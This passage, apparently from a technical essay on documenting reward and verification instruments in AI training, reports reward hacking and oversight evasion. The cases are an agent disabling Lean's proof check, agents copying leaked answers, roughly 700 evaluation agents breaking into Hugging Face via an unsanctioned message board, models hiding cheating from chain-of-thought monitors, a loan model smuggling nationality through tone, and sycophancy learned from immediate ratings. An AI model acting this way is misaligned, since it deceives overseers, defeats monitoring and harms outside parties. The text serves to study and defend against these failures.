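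A "clean" pass is one that matched none of the monitor's patterns. A shortcut missing from the list therefore counts as clean, while a harmless search that matches a pattern counts as hacked. The same monitor supplied the training penalty, so the policy could reduce its hacked passes either by solving tasks legitimately or by finding shortcuts that weren't on the list. The rise in clean passes suggests that much of the improvement is real, but checking a sample of them by hand would provide better evidence than the monitor's count.

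The Qwen team's static judge for web pages has a similar limit. It receives a page's source code and screenshots, so it can't confirm that a menu opens or that a form rejects a bad email address. Policies trained on its scores learned to write longer and longer code, which raised the scores. The team's alternative plans clicks and keystrokes, runs them in a real browser and gives the recording to a judge. Policies trained that way scored higher on test tasks without their output growing. But the plan is fixed before the first click, so the recording doesn't show faults that appear only after some other action.

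### Two full rewards with different faults

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs from Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Both runs received the full reward of 1.00, and in both the verifier ran in an isolated environment where the agent could not rewrite it.

One task was to prove a theorem in Lean. The agent's submission contained a setting that switched off the kernel's check of the proof. The verifier rebuilt the project from the submission, including that setting, and accepted an invalid proof. In the other task, the agent had to work out which telecom records belonged together. It found the hidden answers in a public repository, downloaded them and converted them to the required format. The resulting file was correct and passed all ten tests.

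The Lean fault is visible in the submitted files. It shows that the inventory also needs to record, for each locus, whether the policy can write something there that changes how the instrument works. Gandalf addresses one version of this problem by running only after the agent has finished, on a temporary copy, with tools that can't alter the agent's work.

Nothing in the telecom file shows that its answer was copied. Another agent matched the records using only the data the task supplied, and it received the same reward. A better test of the final file couldn't reliably tell the two outputs apart, because a copied answer can be correct and the difference is in the sequence of actions that produced it.

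The agent's transcript is an incomplete record of those actions. It may not show which files the host computer passed to the verifier, or how the host collected the reward. In the Lean run, the agent also tried to edit some stored build files, but that edit never became part of the submission, so someone reading only the transcript could blame the wrong action.

BenchShield records events in the infrastructure that runs the evaluation. On human-labelled runs, it was 96% accurate at identifying whether a shortcut had been used or was only available, compared with 36% for a detector that had only the transcript. Some cases still need judgement. For example, the same web page may be a legitimate source for one task and a leaked answer for another. BenchShield uses auditing models for these cases and stores their verdicts separately from the recorded events.

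### Putting a price on the path

Once an inventory shows that the sequence of actions can't affect the score, the designer can add a term for it. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) adds one for agents that act on someone's behalf, for example by phoning a bank to settle a billing dispute. Such an agent may get the right result after calling outside business hours or skipping a required identity check. A reward for the result alone doesn't discourage this, and may encourage it if breaking the rules makes success more likely.

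The method keeps the reward for the outcome and adds a program that checks each action together with the state just before it. The program penalizes an action that breaks a written rule and gives credit for meeting a requirement, such as completing the identity check.

The extra term can also supply a training signal where the outcome gives none. Write O for the outcome reward, Φ for the path score and β for its weight, so that the total reward is R = O + βΦ. Within a group of attempts at the same task,

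Var(R) = Var(O) + β²Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

If every attempt fails, O doesn't vary, and only the middle term remains. That term is above zero when some attempts break a rule and others don't, so the policy can still learn which actions to avoid.

When Qwen3-4B, a small model, was tested on TerminalBench, the penalty reduced the average number of harmful actions per run from 3.71 to 0.66. The model solved 9.7% of tasks with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference within the variation between training runs. Productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13 per run, so the model hadn't simply stopped acting. Because it solved so few tasks either way, the experiment gives little evidence about how the penalty would affect a capable model's success rate. On simpler tasks that the researchers built, success stayed high and violations fell to almost none.

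An agent trained only with a penalty for breaking rules, and no outcome reward, can avoid the penalty by doing nothing. In Li and Shi's experiments, task success fell to zero in every such training run. The rules also cover only the actions that someone thought to write down, so a rule against deleting a database does not stop an agent from publishing its contents.

### Effects outside the sandbox

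The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 involved outside systems and other people, the two hardest things to include in a score. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, the main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

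A score for completing the assigned task leaves out any break-in at another company and the work that company's staff must do afterwards. Two agents that submitted the same result would receive the same score, even if only one had attacked anybody. A designer could add a penalty for intrusions, but the evaluator would first have to detect them, and the evidence may be on someone else's computers.

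Reading the agents' written reasoning was one of the few ways that OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened, according to an expert in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026).

### Keeping the reasoning out of the score

The chain of thought is the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. A designer can easily give it to a grader, and there are good reasons to consider this. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, to look for reward hacking in coding tasks. Monitoring the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. Making such a monitor part of the reward also produced more capable and better-behaved agents, as long as optimisation was low.

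The objection is that a reward changes whatever it depends on. Suppose a grader lowers the score whenever the reasoning mentions a plan to cheat. The policy can recover the lost reward by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning the plan. If it only stops mentioning the plan, the cheating continues and the monitor loses its evidence.

OpenAI tries to keep the chain of thought away from its training graders to preserve the ability to monitor reasoning, which its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes as a core goal of its research. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* gives evidence that this ability is worth preserving, since monitors that received only actions and outputs did far worse than monitors that received the reasoning. A grader without access to the chain of thought can't penalise a bad argument or a stated intention to cheat that appears there. A separate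 monitor can still look for them, as long as its findings don't feed back into the reward.

An inventory should therefore mark the chain of thought as "excluded on purpose" rather than "not inspected". Otherwise, an engineer may assume it was left out by mistake and add it to the grader's input.

Exclusions can also fail by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses one such failure, which Anthropic disclosed in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). A technical error had exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The same error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's reasoning, mostly near the end of training.

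Redwood Research suggests applying the inventory's method to random training runs by changing only the chain of thought and checking whether the reward changes by more than its ordinary variation. It also suggests reading 100 random examples of the reward function's input. If 8% of episodes contain the error, the chance that a random 100 include none is about 1 in 4,000, but whoever reads them will recognize the error only if they know that reasoning shouldn't be there. The earlier error affected less than 0.01% of samples, so 100 examples would have less than a 1% chance of including it. An automatic check on every input is better suited to errors that rare.

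OpenAI built an automatic detector and found that some of its graders had received the model's chain of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that the exposure had probably done little harm. Graders with the reasoning agreed with graders without it about as often as two graders without it agreed when their prompts differed slightly. A measure of how well monitors could use the model's reasoning also stayed fairly constant during the affected training.

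The review mostly accepts this conclusion but points out that a small effect could escape these checks. If two slightly different prompts already produce different verdicts 3% of the time, a 1% effect from the reasoning could go unnoticed. Even an effect that small might matter because training runs are so large. The reviewer guesses that the whole run could have used ten trillion tokens, which would make 1% of the 1.5% equal to 1.5 billion tokens. The concern is greatest for statements that are important but rare. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one affected run in a thousand, and the grader penalised only those runs, the model might learn to stop mentioning it while the general measure of monitorability stayed the same. The reviewer puts the chance that the training suppressed something of this kind at roughly 3%.

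A model's chain of thought might be uninformative even if the grader never receives it. Redwood Research notes that training on a model's outputs can also change its reasoning, and that a new model may inherit uninformative reasoning from an older one whose outputs it was trained on. It considers these effects plausibly more important than the small amount of accidental grading. OpenAI also found that models of the Astra class could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed them to try. For the chain of thought, an input check can therefore support at most the entry "the grader does not receive it". Checking whether the reasoning remains informative requires separate tests.

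## Stating the time horizon

The inventory of loci records where an event can change the score. The time-horizon entry records when, and it needs three separate times, because they can differ widely for the same instrument:

- The reward window is the stretch of steps over which training adds up rewards, together with any discount on later ones.
- The moment of measurement is when the instrument examines the work, such as once at submission or every second.
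- The validity period is how long people will treat the verdict as true.

| | Bug-fixing assistant | Shopping assistant | Robot putting books on a shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward window | Until it submits the patch | Until the conversation ends | Until the robot stops or runs out of time |
| Moment of measurement | Once, after submission | When the customer rates the conversation | Every second of the video |
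| Validity period | As long as the project uses the code | As long as the customer owns the product | As long as the books should stay there |

In the coding example, the 14 tests run once, on the day of submission. A developer who reads "the bug is fixed" will expect it to stay fixed in next month's release, but the tests provide no direct evidence about that release. Documentation often covers only the reward window. This is roughly the information required for the planning-horizon entry in Reward Reports, a format for documenting reinforcement learning systems.

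### How a discount shrinks later costs

Reinforcement learning usually trains a policy to maximise the sum of its rewards over a run, with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, write out this sum. At step i of a run that ends at step T, it is

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … + γ^(T−i) r_T

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99, and an action earns 1 point now but leads to a 10-point penalty 300 steps later. The penalty is weighted by 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, so it counts as about 0.49 points. The action still gains about 0.51 points overall, so training encourages it. The penalty would have to exceed about 20 points before training discouraged the action. If the episode ends at step 200, the penalty doesn't count at all, however large it is.

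Small changes in the discount factor have a large effect over long runs. A cost of 10 that arrives after 300 steps counts as 0.49 with γ at 0.99, but as 7.4 with γ at 0.999. The definition of a step also matters, since a step could be a word fragment, a tool call or a whole turn of conversation. If an engineer starts counting each tool call and its result as two steps instead of one, the 300 steps become 600 and the cost at a γ of 0.99 shrinks to 0.02, although the task hasn't changed. The entry should therefore define a step and give the discount factor and the cut-off.

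Many language-model verifiers give one score to a whole answer. The GRPO calculation described earlier has no discount factor, so an early mistake and a late one carry the same weight if both affect that score. The cut-off alone then sets the time horizon, and the entry can read "no discount; one score at submission".

### Scoring unfinished work

Running a coding agent to completion can be expensive, so some developers try to score its work earlier. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng et al., 2026) used a language model to judge unfinished runs against a rubric written for each task. The criteria included whether the agent had found the relevant code and whether it checked for new faults after an edit.

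In the training experiments, the early scores agreed with the final tests about which of two runs was better only about 60% to 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The scores were still useful for training. A small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, solved 51.6% of held-out SWE-bench Verified problems after training on them, compared with 49.7% after training on completed runs. Training on the early scores also used 52.7% fewer tokens, although this figure excludes the work of building the rubrics, which required earlier runs with known test results.

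An early score predicts whether a run will pass the final tests. Its documentation should state the point in the run at which the judge scores it and how often the prediction agrees with the final test results. A user who treats a high early score as a pass will be wrong far more often than the training results suggest.

### A score that follows the clock

Robot developers often want to know how a task is going at every moment, so they use reward models that estimate progress from video. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 such evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. A common measure of an evaluator's quality is value-order correlation, which is how closely its scores rise with elapsed time in successful runs. The idea is that a successful robot usually gets closer to its goal as time passes.

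A control that ignores the video and returns only the share of time elapsed got 1.000 on the index, the highest possible value and higher than any real evaluator. It is useless for detecting setbacks because its output never falls. Some real evaluators have a milder version of the same fault. RoboReward, for example, got 0.807 on the index but an F1 score of only 0.072 for detecting falls in progress.

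Progress and elapsed time differ most in runs with setbacks or unfinished tasks. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, scores followed elapsed time more closely than actual progress in most of the 131 such runs. In one run, a robot putting books back on a shelf knocked the shelf over after 19.6 seconds and lost all its progress. The study plots nine evaluators' scores for this run. Five fell to nearly zero, but two ended higher than before the accident.

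Ordinary accuracy can hide the problem too. Progress rose in about 90% of the one-second intervals in which it changed, so a predictor that always answers "rising" is about 90% accurate on them. Even on a measure that gives rises and falls equal weight, this predictor beat 9 of the 18 specialised single-camera evaluators. The documentation therefore needs to report results for falls separately.

The study's labels are a good model for recording a validity period. Each part of a task has a rule for how long it keeps its credit. An object that must stay in place loses its credit if the robot later knocks it away, while a required action keeps its credit after the robot moves on. In a second set of labels, a completed action never loses its credit. The two sets ended at different values in over a third of the runs, so "the robot put the books on the shelf" and "the books are on the shelf" need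 to be separate target sentences.

The instruction also sets an end point. If it asks for only one book to be put back, the task can be complete while other books still need to be put back. The study compared 322 such pairs, each applying a narrower and a wider instruction to the same moment of the same video. The narrower task was complete and the wider one was typically a little over half done, so the narrower one should have received more credit.

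General-purpose vision-language models gave it more credit in 68% to 90% of pairs when they received the frames in order. Four specialised models from the Robo-Dopamine family did so in only 29% to 38%. A developer can run this check by keeping the video fixed and changing only the instruction. If the score doesn't change as it should, the end point in the instruction doesn't describe what the instrument measures.

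### Whether passing code holds up

A software project's maintainers have to live with a patch after it passes the tests, so their willingness to accept it is a rough forecast of how well it will hold up. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) covers 296 patches that five AI models wrote for problems in SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed the patches without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted.

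The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for disagreement among reviewers. After this adjustment, acceptance averaged about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with about 35 points without it. According to METR, maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

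This is only indirect evidence about durability, because nobody followed the patches after review. Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the reported problem or broke other code, so the tests' verdict was wrong from the start. Objections to code quality are more relevant to the validity period, because verbose code that ignores a project's conventions may work today but make the next change harder.

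The agents also had only one attempt and couldn't respond to feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. In an earlier METR comparison, its staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. That comparison doesn't show whether things have improved since, because it used much larger changes. The human versions averaged over 500 lines of code, compared with about 17 in the later one.

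The 68% figure also shows that a patch accepted once may not be accepted again. The projects had already accepted all the human patches, but their current maintainers would have asked for changes to about a third of them. METR treats this as noise in human judgement. Part of it may come from standards that have changed since the patches were accepted, or from maintainers reviewing without the automatic checks they normally have.

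A more direct test is to make an agent keep working on its own code. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) has 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps each, 574 steps in total. One task starts with writing an interpreter for version 5.1 of the Lua programming language, and each later step requires support for the next version, up to 5.5. Every step starts from the code the agent left behind, and most verifiers retest earlier behaviour. An agent solves a task only if it passes every step.

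Nine models attempted each task four times. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the steps but solved the whole task in only 18.5% of its attempts. Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks went unsolved. Across all models, the share of steps passed fell from 40.7% in the first fifth of a task to 27.8% in the last fifth.

A gap would appear even if every step were a separate task, so the difference between 56.8% and 18.5% is not the rate at which passing code goes bad. If Claude Opus 5.5 had passed each step independently with a probability of 56.8%, it would have completed an eight-step task about 1% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because passes tend to occur in the same runs. Agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a pass, compared with 14.1% of steps that followed a failure.

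Bad code from one step probably makes the next step harder. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found that its program returned "not a number" where the documentation specified 0, but kept this behaviour because it matched the code from the previous release. But strong models and easy tasks also produce long series of passes, and retesting can make an old fault count against several steps. To separate these causes, researchers would have to start each step from a correct solution and compare the results. Zeng and colleagues list this experiment as future work.

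Unchanged code can stop being correct when its requirements change. Lua 5.3 introduced a separate integer type, which changed the results of some calculations, so an interpreter that was correct for Lua 5.2 gives some wrong answers by the 5.3 standard. A validity period should therefore name the version of the requirements as well as a length of time. An instrument can also become less reliable while the requirements stay the same, for example because new policies make different mistakes.

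The agents also affected when their work was measured. Only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the time limit, so in most cases the agent had chosen when to stop. An agent's claim to have finished was weak evidence of success. Steps that agents reported as complete, with no problem mentioned, still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps.

### Ratings that come too early

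People who rate an answer immediately can judge how it reads, but often can't judge what will happen if they follow its advice. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Because the changes were made at once, we can't tell from OpenAI's account how much of the problem came from the ratings.

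In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of early ratings under controlled conditions. They define the value of advice as the sum of what happens to the user after the conversation, over a period long enough for the consequences to appear. A rating given at the end of the conversation reflects the user's forecast of that sum instead. The assistant can raise the forecast, and therefore the rating, by giving better advice or by misleading the user.

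An alternative is hindsight feedback, in which the evaluator learns the outcome before rating the conversation. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could harm people, so another model simulates the outcomes.

In the main experiment, a language model advised customers of an online shop. Each customer needed a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the assistant could see which products had it. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and supplied the preferences for training. The researchers scored the true value of each purchase as follows:

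- Buying nothing scored 0.
- Buying a product without the required feature scored −1.
- Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

Training Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings raised customers' satisfaction but pushed the true value of their purchases below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on hindsight feedback raised both satisfaction and true value.

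The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who rated the assistant after deciding what to buy and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Training method | First rating (1 to 5) | Second rating (1 to 5) | True value | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

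The regret rate measures how often buyers chose to return the product. Someone who saw only the first ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant.

Participants in the study worked through ten shopping scenarios with pre-written answers, and in hindsight they learned just one fact about the product. This is very different from living with a decision for years or gradually coming to depend on an assistant's approval. Liang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulations. The effect on sycophancy in TrustLLM, a separate benchmark, was small. The original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate feedback 0.700 and the hindsight version 0.667 (lower is better).

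### A short horizon chosen on purpose

Extending the reward window has a risk of its own, because it gives the policy more steps in which to set up a high score later. Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose the opposite approach, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). They set the discount factor to zero, so that training adjusts each action only according to the reward for that action. To keep the policy from ignoring the future altogether, an overseer estimates how useful the action will be later, and this approval becomes part of the immediate reward:

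reward = immediate reward + approval

The overseer can think as far ahead as it likes, but its approval must not depend on what the action actually leads to.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its programs passed those tests but did badly on better ones that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the program's success didn't affect the reward for writing the tests. The measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on the held-back tests, even though both methods used the same rewards at each step.

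In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text. By design, nationality predicted the "correct" decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow agreed with it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass on the nationality through the tone of the rewrite, describing the same finances more harshly for one nationality than for another. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality didn't catch this. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decision.

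The loan experiment also gave the researchers a reason to object to hindsight feedback. When they based the approval on a separate, frozen model's decision after it read the rewrite, the hidden signal reappeared. They argue that showing overseers the outcomes of actions can cause the same problem.

This is consistent with the shopping results. In both experiments, the reward depended on what a reader did with the model's text, but the shopping outcome was whether the customer got a suitable product, which the designer wanted, while the loan outcome rewarded the use of nationality, which the designer had forbidden. Measuring later helps if the later measurement is closer to the target property. Otherwise, a longer horizon gives the policy more ways to exploit the error.

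MONA gives up strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A policy trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because nobody would have approved it in advance. But the overseer's forecasts don't have to be perfect. In a simple grid-based simulation, policies learned the task without cheating even when the approval was quite noisy, provided the researchers chose a suitable window, which was sometimes longer than one step.

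The method also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. A flattering answer, or any other answer that misleads the overseer, can win approval immediately. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for future systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, for which they considered better monitoring sufficient.

For a policy trained this way, an entry with only "reward window: one step" would be misleading, since it suggests that nobody considered later effects. The entry should also specify who or what estimates those effects, how far ahead, and with what information.

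## Measuring how often the instrument is wrong

An audit compares an instrument's verdicts with those of an oracle, a more trusted and usually more expensive judge such as a panel of experts. The auditor randomly samples outputs from the policy that the instrument will score. The oracle labels each one right or wrong without seeing the instrument's verdict, and the auditor counts the disagreements. The table shows an invented audit of an answer matcher on 1,000 answers.

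| | Matcher accepts | Matcher rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle: right | 680 | 120 | 800 |
| Oracle: wrong | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that the instrument accepts, here 20 of 200, or 10%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of right outputs that it rejects, here 120 of 800, or 15%. Auditors often combine the two into one number, Youden's J:

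J = 1 − FPR − FNR

Here J is 0.75, which is also the gap between the matcher's acceptance rates for right answers (85%) and wrong ones (10%). A perfect instrument has a J of 1. An instrument with a J of 0 accepts right and wrong outputs equally often, so its verdicts carry no information. J doesn't show which kind of error is more common, so documentation should give both rates too.

Each rate also needs an interval. Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% interval of about 6.6% to 14.9% for the FPR and 12.7% to 17.6% for the FNR. The first is wider because the sample contains only 200 wrong answers. Very small audits provide little information about rare errors. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a proof-checking agent that found the flaw in all 10 invalid proofs, but the interval for its FPR still extends to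 28%. The paper also reverses the terms, calling an accepted invalid proof a "false negative", so documentation should define what counts as a positive.

These intervals assume that each answer belongs to a different prompt. Answers to the same prompt tend to share errors, and Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures among eight answers to one prompt. At that level, 200 wrong answers in groups of eight provide only as much information as about 42 independent ones, and the interval for a 10% rate widens to roughly 4% to 23%. The auditor can label one answer per prompt, or resample whole prompts when calculating the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) took the second approach, resampling whole papers from a set of 82, each of which supplied many of the review comments its judge compared.

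### Percentages that resemble error rates

In the table, 40% of the 300 rejected answers and 97% of the 700 accepted answers were right. People often confuse these percentages with the instrument's error rates, but they depend on how many of the policy's answers are right, so they can change while the error rates stay the same.

This confusion has affected one of the best-known figures in the field. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) generated four answers to each of about 250,000 mathematics problems and collected 226,000 that a common matcher had rejected. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of these rejected answers, or 38.5%, were correct. The paper's abstract misreports this as over 38% of all model-generated responses. A diagram in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) labels 38% as a false negative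 rate, although the text describes it correctly. The actual false negative rate is probably much lower. If the matcher had also accepted 700,000 correct answers, for example, it would be about 11%.

Precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, can mislead in the opposite direction. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) found that three answer matchers had a precision above 99% on mathematics problems, but a matcher with that precision can still have an FPR well above 1%. Suppose 950 of 1,000 answers are right, and a matcher accepts 817 of these and 8 wrong ones. Its precision is 99%, but its FPR is 16% because it accepted 8 of the 50 wrong answers.

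### Choosing the outputs and the oracle

Error rates measured on another model's outputs can be badly wrong for the policy in question. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that worked without reference answers. Its false positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing the answers became stronger. It also rejected 49.0% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

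Experts rarely have time to label 1,000 outputs, so an auditor may ask them to label only 100 accepted and 100 rejected ones. In the invented audit, they would typically find about 3 wrong answers among the accepted and 40 right ones among the rejected. Scaling these counts up to all 1,000 outputs gives 21 and 120, for an FPR of 10.4% and an FNR of 15.0%. But the FPR estimate now depends on only three accepted wrong answers, and chance alone could put it between about 4% and 25%.

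Estimating the FPR requires an independent check of a sample of accepted outputs. The FPR remains unknown if developers re-examine only the rejections and rely on the policy's reward as evidence that the accepted outputs are fine. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what developers observe during training is in general not enough to detect wrongly accepted outputs.

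The oracle's labels also need checking. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as their oracle and compared its labels with human labels on 1,000 examples. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.93. Xu and colleagues counted a rejected answer as correct only if both of their models judged it correct, and a manual review of 200 such answers found one mistake. The review indicates that nearly all of the 87,000 answers were correct, but it doesn't measure how many correct answers the two models missed, so 38.5% may be an underestimate.

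An auditor can sometimes get an oracle by building test cases whose correct verdicts are known in advance. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers in ways that preserve their mathematical meaning, so any rejection was an error. The audit collected 307,420 verdicts without anyone labeling them. However, real policies don't produce these rewrites in the same proportions, so the results show where a matcher fails but not how often it will fail on a given policy's answers.

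The auditor also has to tell the oracle whether to judge the target property or the criterion. In the earlier example of 100 patches, the tests passed 8 of the 40 bad ones and failed 15 of the 60 good ones. The FPR is therefore 20% and the FNR 25% when measured against the target, "the bug is fixed". When measured against the criterion, the FPR is 0 and the FNR is 8.6%, because the only errors are the 5 timeouts among the 58 patches that would pass a flawless run. Someone who reads only the second pair of figures will think the instrument is much better than it is.

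### What a breakdown by category adds

Xin tested four configurations of common mathematics checkers on 43 kinds of rewrite and scored each configuration only on the kinds it is meant to handle.

| Configuration | Equivalent answers accepted |
|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% |
| Three-stage check: exact text, then numbers, then symbolic algebra | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% |
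| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% |

The last two rows show the same library with different settings. About 40% of the reference answers were synthetic. Removing them narrows the range to 57.5% to 88.3% and reverses the order of the top two configurations, so the table doesn't establish which checker is best.

Breaking failures down by cause shows what to repair. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in Math-Verify's default setting, where adding a full stop to an accepted answer could get it rejected. A developer who knew only the total might have spent weeks improving the handling of difficult LaTeX. The three-stage check accepted every equivalent answer it judged, but it returned no verdict for 12.7% of inputs. An audit should count missing verdicts separately, since a checker that crashes on every wrong answer would otherwise seem to have an FPR of zero.

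Xin also tested answers that were wrong by one. The three-stage check allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so it accepted all of these answers when the reference answer was 10,000 or more and none when it was smaller. The overall acceptance rate of 16.0% is misleading because it is just the share of test cases with large reference answers. The rate for this kind of mistake would be zero for a policy working on problems with small answers, and could be close to 100% for one counting large numbers of combinations.

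Some grader errors cannot affect the results. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested a grader on constructed cases and found three errors, all on empty answers, which another part of the system already marks as incorrect.

### Error rates by family

The clearest pattern in published audits is that answer matchers err mostly by rejecting right answers, while language-model judges err mostly by accepting wrong ones. The figures below come from different tasks and oracles, so only large differences between them mean much.

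| Instrument and task | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matchers, mathematics | Precision above 99%; no FPR given | About 14% | Huang and colleagues |
| Answer matcher, general science | Not given | 53% | Huang and colleagues |
| Answer matcher, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | Gupta and Joshi, from Cai and colleagues |
| Language-model judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | Gupta and Joshi, from Cai and colleagues |
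| Weak rubric judge, medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | Gupta and Joshi |
| Weak rubric judge, science | 19.8% | 4.4% | Gupta and Joshi |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | Gupta and Joshi |

The survey gives no denominators for the "false positives" and "false negatives" it reports for MATH-500 and the two rubric judges. If the MATH-500 figures are true rates, J is about 0.90 for the matcher and 0.50 for the judge. AceMath-7B-RM is an exception to the pattern, which is a reason not to guess an instrument's errors from its type.

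Matchers reject more correct answers as the tasks become harder and the models stronger. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the false negative rate reached 22% on Skywork-OR1, a difficult set of mathematics problems. Judges of proofs can be too strict in other ways. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier that rejected a valid proof for leaving out a routine derivation, and another that rejected a definition for using closed intervals instead of the expected open ones, though the two definitions were equivalent.

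Judges can also do much worse on outputs that exploit their weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and generic opening phrases raised the average FPR to 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Cai and colleagues cite a range of 35% to 66.8% and name GPT-4o as their example, so anyone who needs the GPT-4o figure should check the original experiments. These rates were measured under attack and should be reported on a separate line from the ordinary FPR.

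Test suites often pass wrong code. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found incorrect patches among those that passed all the developers' tests. Of the patches that were certainly incorrect, 36.4% made additional, faulty changes to the program's behaviour. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the original tests accept 15.3% of the programs that a larger test suite rejects. Gupta and Joshi add that only about half of the programs on which the two suites disagreed were wrong when someone inspected them. The larger suite had wrongly rejected the rest, which would bring the rate down to roughly 8%.

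The survey also cites an automated attacker that found an incorrect patch that passed the tests for 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks. This figure measures the share of tasks where repeated attempts can get a wrong patch past the tests, and it gives little evidence of how many of an ordinary policy's wrong patches pass. Having a language model write the missing tests can cause correct patches to be rejected. In the same work, 61.9% of such tests were defective and rejected the developers' own fix.

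### Correcting a pass rate

Error rates from an audit make it possible to estimate how many outputs are right in a new batch that nobody has labelled. Write p for the pass rate and θ for the true share of right outputs. Passes consist of right outputs that the instrument accepts and wrong outputs that it accepts, so

p = (1 − FNR)θ + FPR(1 − θ)

and therefore

θ = (p − FPR) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate the prevalence of a disease from the results of an imperfect screening test. Suppose the answer matcher passes 70% of a new batch of 5,000 answers. With an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 15%, J is 0.75, and the estimated share of correct answers is (0.70 − 0.10) / 0.75, or 80%. If the FPR were 30%, J would be 0.55 and the estimate would fall to about 73%.

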